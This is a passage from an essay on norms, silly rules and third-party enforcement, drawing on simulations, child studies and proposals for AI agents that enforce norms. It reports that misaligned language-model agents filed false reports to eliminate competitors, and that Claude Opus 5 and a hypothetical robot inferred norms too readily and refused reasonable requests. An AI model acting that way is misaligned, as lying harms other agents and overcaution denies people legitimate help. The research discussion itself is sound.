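Signaling is not free in practice, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations with different costs. Each group had 100 members, and they simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. An important interaction gained or lost the victim 1 point. They tested three situations:

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Starting counts (α and β) | Effect of many silly rules |
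|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60 percent | 30 and 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signaling becomes more costly |
| False alarm | 60 percent | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups survive better, if signaling is cheap |
| Real failure | 40 percent | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups dissolve faster, if signaling is cheap |

In the stable group, members already know that enforcement works, so silly rules only take points away. With 60 percent punishers, a victim under an important rule gains 0.2 points on average. Each member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth about 0.1 points. If each signal takes 0.02 points, a punisher in a group without silly rules gives up 0.02 to gain 0.1. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, the same punisher signals ten times for each important interaction, loses 0.2 points and would do better to leave. Non-punishers lose nothing, so when signaling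 takes this many points, silly rules drive away the punishers, who make the group worth joining.

In the false-alarm scenario, enforcement works as well as before, but something has shaken members' confidence in it. Their starting estimate is still 0.6, but it now rests on so little evidence that a single non-punisher lowers it to 0.4, compared with 0.59 in the stable group. Members who have bad luck early on may therefore leave a good group, and after leaving they see nothing that could change their minds. When there are many silly rules that take little effort to follow, members lose little by staying a bit longer to find out more. About 75 percent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after the time it takes to have 250 important interactions, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing.

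When enforcement has really failed, most members no longer punish, so a victim loses 0.2 points on average and everyone would be better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules mostly collapsed within the time of a few important interactions, while groups with fewer took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count a quick collapse as a success because members stop relying on protection that no longer exists. Real people often can't leave so easily. A resident who learns that nobody will protect her handbag may have nowhere else to live, but she can lock the bag away.

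The model depends heavily on the assumption that the same people punish violations of both kinds of rule. Suppose that 60 percent of the people in a home would object to a theft, but only 30 percent would object when somebody passes the tin the wrong way. A resident with no initial opinion watches how two bystanders react to important violations and how 18 react to silly ones. On average, she will see 6.6 objections. She then estimates the share of people who would object at (1 + 6.6)/22, or about 0.35, and concludes that the group will not protect her, although it would. Without the silly rule, she would have been much less certain but less likely to be badly wrong. A silly rule that people have stopped enforcing can therefore make a group seem less protective than it is.

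### Practice at punishing

The members in this model all know how to punish, but the agents in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) have to learn how. They are reinforcement learners that see only the pixels around them and begin by acting at random. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, move around a small world with 24 kinds of berry, each a different color.

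One kind of berry is poisonous. Eating it has no noticeable effect for 100 steps, but after that the agent gets less from every berry it eats. By then it has eaten many others, so it is very hard for the agent to work out which one caused this. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. If the group has a taboo on a berry, an agent that eats one changes color in the eyes of the others, though not in its own. Firing at an agent that is marked in this way earns points, while firing at an unmarked one loses them:

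| Event | Acting agent | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 | – | +4 |
| Eating a berry while poisoned | +1 | – | +1 |
| Punishing a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Punishing an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The group loses 20 points even when a punishment is correct, about as much as it loses when poisoned agents eat seven berries. Enforcing a taboo on a harmless berry therefore seems entirely wasteful.

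Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboos, populations with a taboo on a poisonous berry (the important rule), and populations with both that taboo and one on a harmless berry (the silly rule). They trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules. The populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Those with the important rule did, because a punishment soon after eating the berry is much easier to connect with it than the poison's effect 100 steps later. After the early stage of learning, they also earned more total reward than the populations without taboos, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

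The agents learned the necessary skills in a fixed order. First they stopped firing at unmarked agents. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, so the number of correct punishments rose. They began to avoid the forbidden berries only after that, because an agent has no reason to respect a taboo until others can enforce it. Punishments then became rarer because there was less to punish.

The silly rule sped up this sequence. With two forbidden berries, agents at first broke more taboos and punished one another more often. This gave them more practice at spotting, chasing and hitting violators, which works the same way for either berry. To comply, an agent has to learn to recognize each forbidden berry separately, but it learns faster when the others punish quickly and reliably. Later in training, the populations with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than those with one.

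Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods of about 100 million steps and compared how much the populations earned in each. Those with the silly rule earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. The clear advantage therefore lasted from roughly 300 million to 500 million steps. By the end of training, the populations with the silly rule no longer earned measurably more.

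#### Testing agents one at a time

When eight agents learn together, each affects what the others do, so it is hard to tell what any one of them has learned. Köster and colleagues therefore copied agents at 20 points in training and put each copy in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. The copies did not learn any further. They measured how many steps, up to 30, each copy took to eat the berry or punish the marked agent.

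Agents from populations with the silly rule punished more quickly and avoided the poisonous berry more. They had also learned to avoid the harmless forbidden berry. The agents showed these skills even with no other agent to react to, so each agent had learned them.

It is less certain that practice at punishing caused the improvement. If it did, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training should have spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation between the two was strong among populations with only the important rule (−0.79), but weaker among those with the silly rule (−0.39) and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The tests with single objects gave a similar result, with −0.86 for the important rule alone and −0.46 with the silly rule (p = 0.085).

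The correlations may simply be weaker because nearly all the populations with the silly rule punished a lot early on and got poisoned little later, which leaves little variation to correlate. The comparison between conditions was an experiment, so the silly rule did cause the higher earnings, but how it did so remains open. Köster and colleagues could test the practice explanation more directly by letting agents practice on scripted violators, with no second taboo. If those agents improved just as much, a group would need the practice but not the silly rule.

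Some further tests in the 2020 version of the study fit the practice explanation. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or when the poison took longer to act, though its advantage did not rise steadily with either. Köster and colleagues had predicted a larger advantage in these cases because both changes make the poison harder to identify. More kinds of berry probably also make violations of the important rule rarer, which would give agents less practice. Some populations with only the important rule later went back to punishing unmarked agents, while none of those with the silly rule did. More stable enforcement could be useful even after the earnings have evened out.

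The designers also helped the agents by choosing the taboos, marking every violator automatically and awarding 15 points for each correct punishment. So the results show that silly rules can help agents learn to enforce rules when enforcement is already rewarded, but not why anyone would start enforcing a silly rule or how a group would come to have one.

### How advice turns into a prohibition

The experiments in *Norms emerge through iterated learning* suggest an answer to the second question. As participants retold a warning that purple berries were unsafe for Hibbles, they increasingly agreed that Glerks were forbidden to eat them. Agreement started at 1.39 on a scale from 1 to 6 and rose by about 0.6 points with each generation. The result was close to a true silly rule, since the berries had never been bad for Glerks.

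Two small tendencies could explain how advice turns into a rule. Teachers keep their advice short, so "Don't eat the purple berries because they are poisonous" soon becomes "Don't eat the purple berries". Learners who hear only the short version tend to take it as a prohibition. Neither tendency has to be strong, because the effects add up as people pass the message on.

The main study used actions that really were dangerous for the group itself, such as swimming in a river that would freeze the swimmer's blood. The original text warned of the danger but didn't mention a rule or a punishment. Average agreement that the action was forbidden still rose from 3.48 among people who had just read that text to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and agreement that the group punished it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

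People also added reasons that the original text did not give. When it said only that Glerks found the berries "icky", agreement that the berries were unsafe rose from 2.68 to 4.62 over the generations. In another study, the original text said that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries but gave no reason, and over the generations more participants added one. If a nurse tells the care robot that passing the tin to the right is unhygienic, the robot should take this as some evidence that the rule is important, but somebody may have come up with that reason long after the rule began.

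All the participants were American adults, and nobody had to enforce anything, so the studies show how people come to believe in a norm more than how a group comes to uphold one. But the studies weaken the argument that silly rules must be useful because every society has so many. Such rules could build up as people shorten their advice. Köster and colleagues also caution that higher earnings in their simulation don't prove that human groups developed silly rules for that reason.

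### Do people generalize about enforcement?

Both models require enforcement to generalize across rules. In the first, someone who punishes violations of one rule also punishes violations of the others. In the second, skill at punishing carries over from one taboo to the next. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in people. They studied metanorms, which are norms about how to react when somebody breaks a norm.

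The researchers asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to 17 violations, such as swearing at a children's daycare center. Participants could choose to do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid the person in future or make a derogatory remark. They then guessed how other people had reacted to 22 different violations and saw the real answers, which the researchers had selected so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment, for example gossip. Finally, participants judged the first 17 violations again.

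Participants who had seen mostly gossip became more likely to choose it. In the researchers' statistical model, the probability rose from 2.6 to 6.0 percent, compared with an increase of about one percentage point among those who had seen mostly one of the other punishments. Participants who had seen mostly avoidance or mostly derogatory remarks also became more likely to choose that punishment, but the increases were smaller, from 1.2 to 2.7 percent for avoidance and from 1.0 to 1.6 percent for derogatory remarks. Each of these increases was clearly larger than in only one of the two comparison groups. The examples included none of the violations used in the test, so participants must have learned something more general than how to react to a particular act.

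This is slight support for the idea that enforcement carries over. The participants said what they would do but did not have to confront anybody, and 293 of the 314 were women. No group saw people mostly do nothing, so Désilets and colleagues cannot tell how much of the general increase in punishment came from the examples rather than from answering the same questions twice. They also did not test whether people who see others enforce a silly rule become readier to enforce an important one.

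If people do generalize this way, they may also generalize from inaction. At the start, participants chose to do nothing in 73 percent of cases. Staff at a home with dozens of silly rules that nobody enforces might learn not to enforce other rules either.

Compliance with a silly rule also reveals little about who would enforce it. In online experiments with 14,034 people, reported in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), between 55 and 70 percent followed an arbitrary rule even though it cost them something, they were anonymous and breaking it would have hurt no one. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, outsiders obey only when a punisher is watching, so every act of obedience reveals that a punisher is present. But if most people would pass the tin to the left even when alone, a resident who watches them do so learns little about whether they would speak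 up for her. To find out, she has to see what happens when someone passes it the wrong way.

### Are children right to be so eager?

In both models, the whole group shares the silly rules. Group members in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model all know the rules from the start, and in the other model every berry eater sees the same marks on violators. The models therefore don't show that three-year-olds' eagerness to see norms helps a group by giving it more rules to enforce.

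A child who decides after one demonstration that the television remote belongs on the high shelf has made up her own rule. When she scolds a resident for leaving it on the sofa, she is acting like the berry agents that fire at an unmarked agent, which loses the group 55 points instead of 20. Other people may also think the rule is real, and if nobody backs her up, they will take this as a sign that enforcement is weak.

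An eager child could still benefit if her guesses about the rules are usually right. She would start enforcing the group's real rules earlier than a more cautious child, and become competent at it sooner. Children may also practice by correcting playmates and puppets over games in which a mistake hardly matters. Neither model tests this, because no agent has to guess what the rules are. The agents also punish because it earns them 15 points, whereas Heyes thinks young children's enforcement may often be just a reaction to the discomfort of seeing something unfamiliar.

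An experiment with children could come closer to showing whether arbitrary rules help a group enforce useful ones. Researchers could teach some groups of preschoolers one rule for a shared game and others the same rule plus an arbitrary one, with equal time to play. Later they could introduce a rule that protects something, such as not stepping on another child's drawing, and see which groups enforce it sooner and with fewer false accusations. Until someone does this, the berry game is a reason to think that shared arbitrary rules may help a group of learners, but it gives little reason to invent new ones.

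### Should AI groups have silly rules?

Developers who run groups of AI agents usually have better ways to make enforcement robust than adding silly rules. If agents need to know how many others will punish, developers can publish a record of past punishments, as Vinitsky and colleagues did. If agents need practice enforcing rules, developers can stage violations of the important ones in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. Human groups can't do either very easily, which is part of why they have silly rules.

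Language-model agents may not choose to rely on one another for enforcement. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed which rules to adopt in three simulated environments. In 30 runs, they never proposed that agents should give something up to punish one another. The many penalties they did propose would all be imposed by an overseer or the simulation itself. If a reliable overseer punishes every violation, members don't have to wonder who else will enforce the rules or practice enforcing them themselves, so silly rules would burden the group without helping it.

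When agents police one another, the main difficulty may be dishonesty. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report violations in three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, competing as chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were bad actors, in some cases because the researchers had trained the underlying model on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. At first, any report immediately removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents trained in this way used false reports to remove competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

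In the fishing setting, the same bad agents mostly told the truth. Everyone depended on the same fish, so even a selfish agent gained by reporting others who took too many. Breaking a silly rule, by definition, harms no one, so an agent that wants a competitor removed loses nothing by lying about who broke it. Ye and Steinhardt did not vary the number of rules, but their results suggest that each additional silly rule would give dishonest agents another pretext.

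Their remedy suggests a more promising use for arbitrary rules. They keep a reliability score for each agent, based on its record, and punish repeated false reports more and more heavily. Their best version removed half as many good agents as the simple version while catching the same share of bad ones. A silly rule whose violations are easy to check, such as a required word in every message, could help show early whose reports are reliable. But planted test cases under an important rule would also do this, without adding requirements for anyone.

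More rules also make things harder for newcomers. The agents that Wynn and colleagues tested had only one enforced norm to learn, and they copied members' habits as well. Arbitrary norms suit a test like the one Li and colleagues built, but that doesn't justify adding them to a group that does real work.

#### Robots in a group that already has them

A care robot will mostly meet silly rules that people made long before it arrived. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it should learn these rules but keep them separate from the important ones. Otherwise it could make two mistakes. First, it might expect all rules to vary equally from place to place, when silly rules can differ for any reason or none and important ones usually differ for a practical reason. A robot that moves to another home should expect a new way of passing the tin, but still expect people to check for allergies. Second,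 when it can't follow every rule, it might relax them all equally. If an alarm goes off while it is handing out biscuits, it should immediately stop following the rule about the tin but still keep the exits clear.

How robots affect the information that people get from silly rules is still an open question. Suppose that 60 percent of the people in a home object when someone passes the tin the wrong way, and that half the bystanders are now robots. If the robots never object and residents count them like anyone else, residents will see only 30 percent of bystanders object and may think that enforcement has broken down. If the robots always object, residents will see 80 percent object and may trust their neighbors too much. Residents do best if they count only the people. This leaves them with ten observations instead of 20 and raises the standard deviation of their estimate from about 0.10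 to 0.14, but the estimate at least describes the people who would have to protect them.

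## Enforcing norms on others

Third-party enforcement means correcting or sanctioning someone for a violation that did not harm the enforcer. A robot does this when it objects to the biscuit tin going the wrong way. A bystander who shouts at a thief for taking a resident's handbag is also enforcing a norm, whereas the resident would be defending herself. Three-year-olds do something similar when they object to the way a puppet plays. An engineer has to separate this behavior from its motives, because a group may need its members to enforce norms without needing them to have a child's reasons for doing so.

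### Why children correct others

Psychologists have suggested several motives for children's enforcement of norms. Children may care how members of their group do things. They may be upholding what an adult has shown them, or, as Heyes argues, they may just dislike the unexpected. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* adds that children may be imitating their parents, and notes that researchers have reached little consensus.

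Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, favor the first explanation. They argue that fear of sanctions can explain why a child follows a norm, but not why she demands that others follow it. A child who enforces an arbitrary rule when nothing is at stake for her seems to care about the group's ways for their own sake. They see no evidence of this in other apes. In an experiment they describe, dominant chimpanzees punished thieves who took their own food, by collapsing the table it was on, but did not punish thieves who took food from other chimpanzees, even from relatives.

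This argument rules out fear, but not reward. Heyes points out that a child who corrects someone may get a warm response from a watching adult, which would encourage the child to do it again.

Adults also seem to have a special influence. Rakoczy, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Bigger knows better*, found that children from the age of three preferred to learn simple rule games from adults rather than from other children. The children took the adult's way to be correct, not just better. But children also object to what adults do. In the study of neural computations, even the youngest child, aged 41 months, asked an adult who was breaking a norm why they were doing that.

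#### Following a norm without enforcing it

In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) tried to separate respect for a norm from the wish to please a particular person. They invited 104 children aged about three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. Each child chose a plate, a cup, a tea and a snack. After each choice, somebody on a video call recommended a less appealing option, such as vegetables instead of a donut. Two of the four recommendations were phrased as norms ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") and two as preferences ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack"). The speaker was an adult for half the children and a six-year-old girl for the other half.

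The children gave up their own choice for 28 percent of the norms and about 19 percent of the preferences. The difference held for both the adult speaker and the six-year-old speaker, which suggests that the children were not just obeying adults. However, an adult host repeated every recommendation, and the six-year-old may have seemed like an authority to children half her age. The adult speaker also had somewhat more influence overall, but the study was too small to show whether this was due to chance.

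It is also unclear what made the norms more persuasive. They used "we" and "always" and named the group, while the other sentences used "I" and "today" and did not name it.

At the end of each session, a puppet ignored the recommendations, and the children protested only 6 percent of the time. Children can therefore follow a norm without enforcing it. They may have been reluctant to demand something they had mostly not done themselves. Children in Schmidt and colleagues' 2011 experiment also hardly ever objected when they had not copied the adult's action.

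#### Insiders and outsiders

If children enforce norms because they care about their own group's ways, they should mind less when an outsider does things differently. *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012) tested this with 64 three-year-olds. The child, an adult and a puppet called Max belonged to a group called the Daxos and had matching bracelets. Another puppet, Henri, had a different bracelet and a French accent, and said he was a Fendi from very far away.

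The adult showed the child either a simple game or how to make something, such as a drawing of a fish. Then, while the adult was turned away writing, one of the puppets played the game differently or destroyed what the adult had made. A second experiment, with 32 other children, included only the game. The outsider had no accent, and the adult no longer said "We do it like this!", which might have seemed to exclude him.

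The table shows how many of the 16 children in each group objected at least once.

| What the puppet did | Member of the child's group | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Played the game differently | 13 | 6 |
| Played the game differently (second experiment) | 12 | 6 |
| Destroyed the adult's work | 11 | 11 |

Children's caring about how "we" play explains the results for the game more directly than discomfort at the unexpected does. Discomfort does not easily explain them because the two puppets made the same unexpected move, although Heyes could reply that children have weaker expectations of a stranger. Deference to the adult does not explain them, because the adult had demonstrated the same action in both cases. Caring about how "we" play does not explain why children defended the destroyed drawings against insiders and outsiders alike. Concern for the person harmed probably matters more there.

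Speaking up may also have helped the children stay on good terms with the violator, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only 16 children. When they later chose which puppet should play with a toy, they usually picked Max, but only 7 of the 16 did so after he had destroyed the adult's work. Those 7 had protested in 2.7 of the 4 tasks on average, compared with 1.1 for the others. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children who had said little may have shunned Max instead of protesting.

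Other experiments have found harsher treatment of outsiders, and *Children’s Third-Party Punishment of Unfairness in Outgroups* describes the findings as mixed. In one experiment, whose abstract Bownds (2014) reproduces, six- and eight-year-olds could give something up to punish selfish sharing. Children of both ages punished outsiders more. The six-year-olds also punished more when the victim belonged to their own group, but the eight-year-olds treated victims from both groups equally.

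These results are compatible if correcting and punishing mean different things to children. When children correct Max, they tell him how Daxos play, which may not seem to concern Henri. Punishing someone means taking something away, and children may be more willing to do that to an outsider.

#### Eight societies

Earlier studies of how children enforce conventions had all involved middle-class families in Europe and North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies for *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2022). Three groups lived in cities in Argentina, Germany and India, and five in rural communities in Africa and South America.

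Half the children learned to sort blocks by color, and half learned to sort them by shape. Each child then watched another child play. At first, both children in a pair had learned the same rule. Later, the researchers paired children who had learned different rules, without telling them that the rules differed. The children who were watching intervened about three and a half times as often when the rules differed. This increase appeared in every society, though less clearly in Leipzig.

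The effect was largest among the Haiǁom children of Namibia. The researchers had expected it to be smallest there, because the Haiǁom until recently lived as mobile hunter-gatherers, and such groups tend to tolerate rule-breaking. The children may have been used to resolving problems among themselves, since they often play without adults. Children in Leipzig intervened least. This fits a finding that German adults consider confrontation less appropriate, and gossip or doing nothing more appropriate, than Indian and Argentinian adults do.

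When correcting another child, children in the cities stated the rule about as often as they simply told the child to stop, while those in the rural communities mostly told the child to stop. The children seldom gave reasons for correcting others, so the recordings could not show whether they wanted to uphold the rule, teach it or keep the other child out of trouble.

Only 20 of the 188 children who were playing switched to the observer's rule. Those who switched did so after an average of 22 interventions, compared with 9 for those who did not switch. None of the players had really been playing wrongly, since each was following the rule they had learned. AI agents from two developers could get into the same kind of dispute. Repeated objections would not reveal that the agents had learned different rules, but stating the rule might.

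Correcting a playmate took little effort, but enforcement that requires a real sacrifice develops less evenly across societies. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite a study of six societies that reliably detected such enforcement by age nine or ten in only four of them. Among adults, according to Heyes, it is common in economic games, where an experimenter is always watching, but rare in everyday life in Western populations when nobody is watching. In small-scale societies, people seldom make sacrifices to punish others unless somebody has seriously harmed them or their relatives.

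#### A test of the motives

A method from research on helping could separate the motives more clearly. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* (Tomasello, 2023) describes an experiment in which young children's pupils widened when they saw an adult who needed help, and returned to normal whether the child or somebody else helped. Researchers could also measure children's pupils while a puppet breaks a rule. A child who wants the group to uphold the rule should be satisfied when anyone corrects the puppet. A child who wants approval should prefer to correct the puppet herself. A child who only dislikes the unexpected should relax as soon as the puppet goes back to the usual way of playing, even if nobody has corrected it.

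### The case for AI that enforces norms

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI agents should help enforce norms as well as comply with them. Laws and norms depend partly on ordinary people who penalize violations, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that breaks the law. If AI agents take over these dealings and never refuse anyone, people and firms will have less reason to comply.

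Suppose a supplier has 100 equally valuable customers and could gain the value of 20 customers by cheating its workers. If 30 customers would leave over this, cheating does not pay. But suppose half the customers then hand their purchasing over to agents that consider only price and quality. About 15 of the remaining 50 would still leave, so cheating now pays. Together the agents have removed the deterrent, although none of them has broken a rule.

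This argument doesn't require an AI agent to have a child's motives. Hadfield and her co-authors mention three reasons people may punish others even when it leaves them worse off: an inborn taste for it, another norm that requires it, or a wish to signal that they still support the group's order. The last two don't depend on human psychology. An agent could also punish simply because its owner told it not to buy from suppliers that cheat their workers.

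Hadfield and her co-authors define punishment broadly, to include criticism, mockery and refusing to cooperate, and many such acts take little effort. Heyes's evidence that people rarely punish concerns acts that leave the punisher worse off, so it is compatible with their argument that social order depends on punishment. The case for AI enforcement is therefore mainly a case for mild sanctions.

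Even mild sanctions require difficult judgments. The essay describes an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges the retailer to drop one of them. Depending on the version, the supplier is said to have treated its workers unfairly, opposed the official's re-election or insulted a wealthy resident. Another supplier is accused of not paying its taxes, either by a court or by people on social media. An agent that boycotts too readily could help the official punish political opponents, while one that never boycotts makes cheating easier.

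Hadfield and her co-authors do not want agents to pressure trading partners over party politics. They propose "Model Specification Institutions", which would set standards for agents and answer their questions about doubtful cases. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries could make the decisions, and AI developers would not choose the members. Communities could also use existing tools, such as digital certificates and reputation scores, to tell agents which partners mostly comply.

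### Four ways to respond to a violation

An AI system that notices a violation can do several things besides ignoring it:

- It can decline to take part. If a resident asks the care robot to take another resident's biscuits, the robot can refuse.
- It can voice disapproval by telling the violator that the act is wrong.
- It can report the violation to someone else, such as the manager.
- It can punish the violator by imposing a further cost, such as refusing to do business with a firm because of something it did to somebody else.

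Declining mostly means complying with the norm oneself. The argument from the Knight essay goes further, because the agents in the supplier example would refuse ordinary purchases to make cheating costly, which is a mild form of punishment. An agent that merely refused to help anybody cheat would therefore not meet the concern.

#### Policing imaginary norms

A system that infers norms too readily, as the orchard learner and Claude Opus 5 did, will correct people who have done nothing wrong. Even if the robot applies a false norm only to itself, residents may suffer when it turns down reasonable requests.

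How certain the robot should be that a norm exists before correcting someone depends on how much good or harm the correction could do. Let *p* be the probability that the norm exists, *B* the good the correction would do if the norm exists, and *H* the harm it would do if the norm doesn't. Correcting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

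Suppose a nurse is about to hand a resident a biscuit without reading the resident's wristband. A needless reminder from the robot would be a small annoyance, but a useful one could prevent an allergic reaction. If a useful reminder would do 50 times as much good as a needless one would do harm, the robot should speak up even if it thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that the check is required. If a mistaken rebuke for passing the biscuit tin to the right would do three times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the robot should be more than 75 percent sure that the norm exists before telling a resident off. For a formal complaint that could get a nurse fired over a minor breach, the harm of a mistake might be 99 times the good of being right, and the robot would have to be more than 99 percent sure.

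The objection is therefore strongest against severe responses to minor matters. It is a weak reason for the robot to stay silent when asking a question could prevent serious harm.

#### Standing

People may accept that a rule exists and still question whether the robot should enforce it. The robot doesn't eat biscuits, so nobody can in turn correct it for taking two. Children also seem to care who enforces a rule. According to *Children's Evaluations and Expectations of Forgiveness Following Second‐ and Third‐Party Interventions*, by the age of six, American children see adults as more obliged than other children to punish antisocial behavior.

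Standing matters little when the robot only declines to take part, because it is controlling its own conduct. People may also accept refusals that an AI makes on someone's behalf, as they did in the experiments on sharing money. But in those experiments the model acted for the person who had received the offer, so it was not enforcing a norm as a third party.

A robot that lacks the standing to enforce a norm can sometimes act on the authority of people who have it. If the residents have agreed that nobody should carry hot drinks in the corridor and have asked the robot to remind people, it can say so. The retailer's agent similarly relies on the retailer's authority when it refuses a supplier on the retailer's instructions. The objection is strongest when an AI system enforces a norm that it inferred itself and nobody asked it to enforce.

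#### One mistake in many copies

If each of 1,000 care workers independently has a 1 percent chance of believing in a rule that doesn't exist, about ten will believe in it, and anyone they scold can easily find a colleague who disagrees. If 1,000 robots run on one model and always make the same mistakes, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them makes this mistake and a 1 percent chance that they all do. The average number of mistaken enforcers is the same, but when the robots are wrong, every robot will support the others.

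The robots could then make the imaginary rule real, at least by Hadfield and Weingast's punishment-based definition. If residents start avoiding the armchair because every robot objects when they sit in it, a newcomer would reasonably conclude that a norm exists. The one advantage of shared errors is that a single update can correct every copy.

Copies also make boycotts more severe. In the supplier example, if all 50 purchasing agents left over the same accusation, the supplier would lose 65 of its 100 customers. That would be an effective deterrent if the accusation was true, but it could ruin an honest firm if it was false. Declining and voicing disapproval are less dangerous, as long as other people can still contradict the robots, but even mild punishments add up.

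#### Resentment and excessive trust

Residents may resent a robot that rebukes them, or trust it so much that they accept rules that don't exist. The children in the sorting game mostly ignored corrections from other children, but a confident robot that works for the home may seem more like an adult who knows the rules. Both problems are worse if the robot just says "Don't do that". The robot would do better to say, "The nurses have asked people to keep hot drinks out of the corridor." The resident can then check with the nurses, or explain that they gave her permission.

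A robot can also speak up without accusing anyone. Asking "Has somebody checked her wristband?" may protect the resident as well as a rebuke would, and it allows for the possibility that a nurse has just checked it. The risks of resentment and excessive trust are therefore reasons for the robot to be careful about how it words its reminders and how often it gives them, not reasons to always stay silent.

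#### Reporting and punishing

Reporting lets the robot leave the decision to someone with more knowledge and authority. This safeguard fails if people act on reports without checking them, which would invite false reports like those in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. Even honest reports can do harm in a care home, because residents may stop talking freely near a robot that passes on everything it hears.

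But some victims depend on others to report harm. If a resident with dementia has bruises she can't explain, a robot that only refuses to hurt her does nothing to protect her from anyone else. The care home should decide beforehand which signs the robot must report and to whom, and should tell residents and staff. The robot would then be carrying out a duty people gave it, and a person would investigate before anyone was punished.

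Punishing needs more justification than the other responses. *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* (Twardawski and Hilbig, 2020) distinguishes punishing to even out the harm done (retribution) from punishing to stop the offender or others from doing the same thing (prevention). Many studies suggest that people punish mainly for retribution, although more recent evidence points to several motives. The Knight essay's case for AI enforcement relies on prevention, so it gives the robot no reason to punish when a reminder would work just as well. If a resident pushes into the snack queue, the robot can ask her to go to the back. Refusing to bring her tea for the rest of the day would withhold care that the home owes her.

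Prevention can justify the retailer's boycott when the supplier has a strong incentive to cheat and a reminder is unlikely to change that. But the retailer should authorize the policy, and the agent should rely on a public finding, such as a court judgment, instead of its own guess about what the community disapproves of. The supplier can appeal a judgment, and the agents can resume buying from it if it wins, but it can't appeal a norm that 50 copies of one model have inferred privately.

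## Telling a bad norm from a good one

An AI system can infer a norm correctly and still do wrong by following it. Suppose the care home's staff make each new colleague stand up at lunch while they read out her mistakes and jeer. If someone won't join in, the others soon refuse to swap shifts with them. The care robot records everything that goes wrong in the home, so the staff ask it to do the reading. The custom is a norm by Hadfield and Weingast's punishment-based definition, so a robot that learned local norms perfectly would learn to read out the new colleague's mistakes.

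In a mathematical model published in 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson showed that punishment can keep cooperation stable in a large group, but can do the same for almost any other behavior. This works if members punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers. Suppose an employee finds joining in jeering as unpleasant as losing an hour. If she refuses, ten colleagues each snub her, and each snub is as bad as losing half an hour. Joining in is therefore like losing one hour and refusing is like losing five, so she joins in, and her colleagues may be doing so for the same reason. The calculation would be the same for a rule about washing hands before lunch, because it doesn't include whether the rule does any good. An AI system therefore can't judge a norm by how harsh the punishments are or how many people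 impose them.

### How children separate morality from convention

Children have a partial defense against such norms. Beginning in the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues, including Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, developed social domain theory, which holds that children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Moral rules concern harm, rights and justice, and no authority can cancel them. Conventions are arbitrary rules that help a group run smoothly, and the right authority can change them.

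Most of the evidence comes from a standard interview, which Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, describe before criticizing the theory. The interviewer tells a child about a violation, such as hitting a classmate or coming to school without the uniform, and asks:

1. Is it wrong, and how bad is it?
2. Would it be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
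3. Would it be wrong in other places too?
4. Why is it wrong?

From about age three and a half, children typically say that hitting is serious and would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and they mention the harm to the victim. They see breaking a convention as less serious. BOLD's *Young children don’t blindly adopt adult norms* explains that preschoolers agree that a school could change a convention but insist that people should still follow a moral norm.

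Other methods support the distinction. Heiphetz and Young (2016) asked preschoolers and adults whether only one side of a disagreement could be right. Both groups said so more often about widely shared moral beliefs, such as that sharing is better than pulling someone's hair, than about controversial ones, such as whether it is better to help someone with a project or make them cookies. *Children Intend to Teach Conventional but Not Moral Norms Selectively* (Karadağ and Soley) found that Turkish five- and six-year-olds preferred to teach conventions to members of their own group, but showed no such preference when teaching moral norms.

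*The Emergence of Social Adaptation*, by Ritov, Engelmann and colleagues, describes a study in which four- to six-year-olds watched videos of preschoolers using force in play, in disputes over property and without provocation. By the age of six, children accepted some of these acts and rejected others, partly according to how the victim was affected. A robot that objected to all pushing would miss distinctions that six-year-olds make.

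Applying the interview questions to the lunch custom gives the right answer. If the staff dropped their rule about the biscuit tin, nobody would have a reason to pass it to the left. But the jeering would hurt the newcomer just as much if the manager allowed it.

### Holding out against a majority

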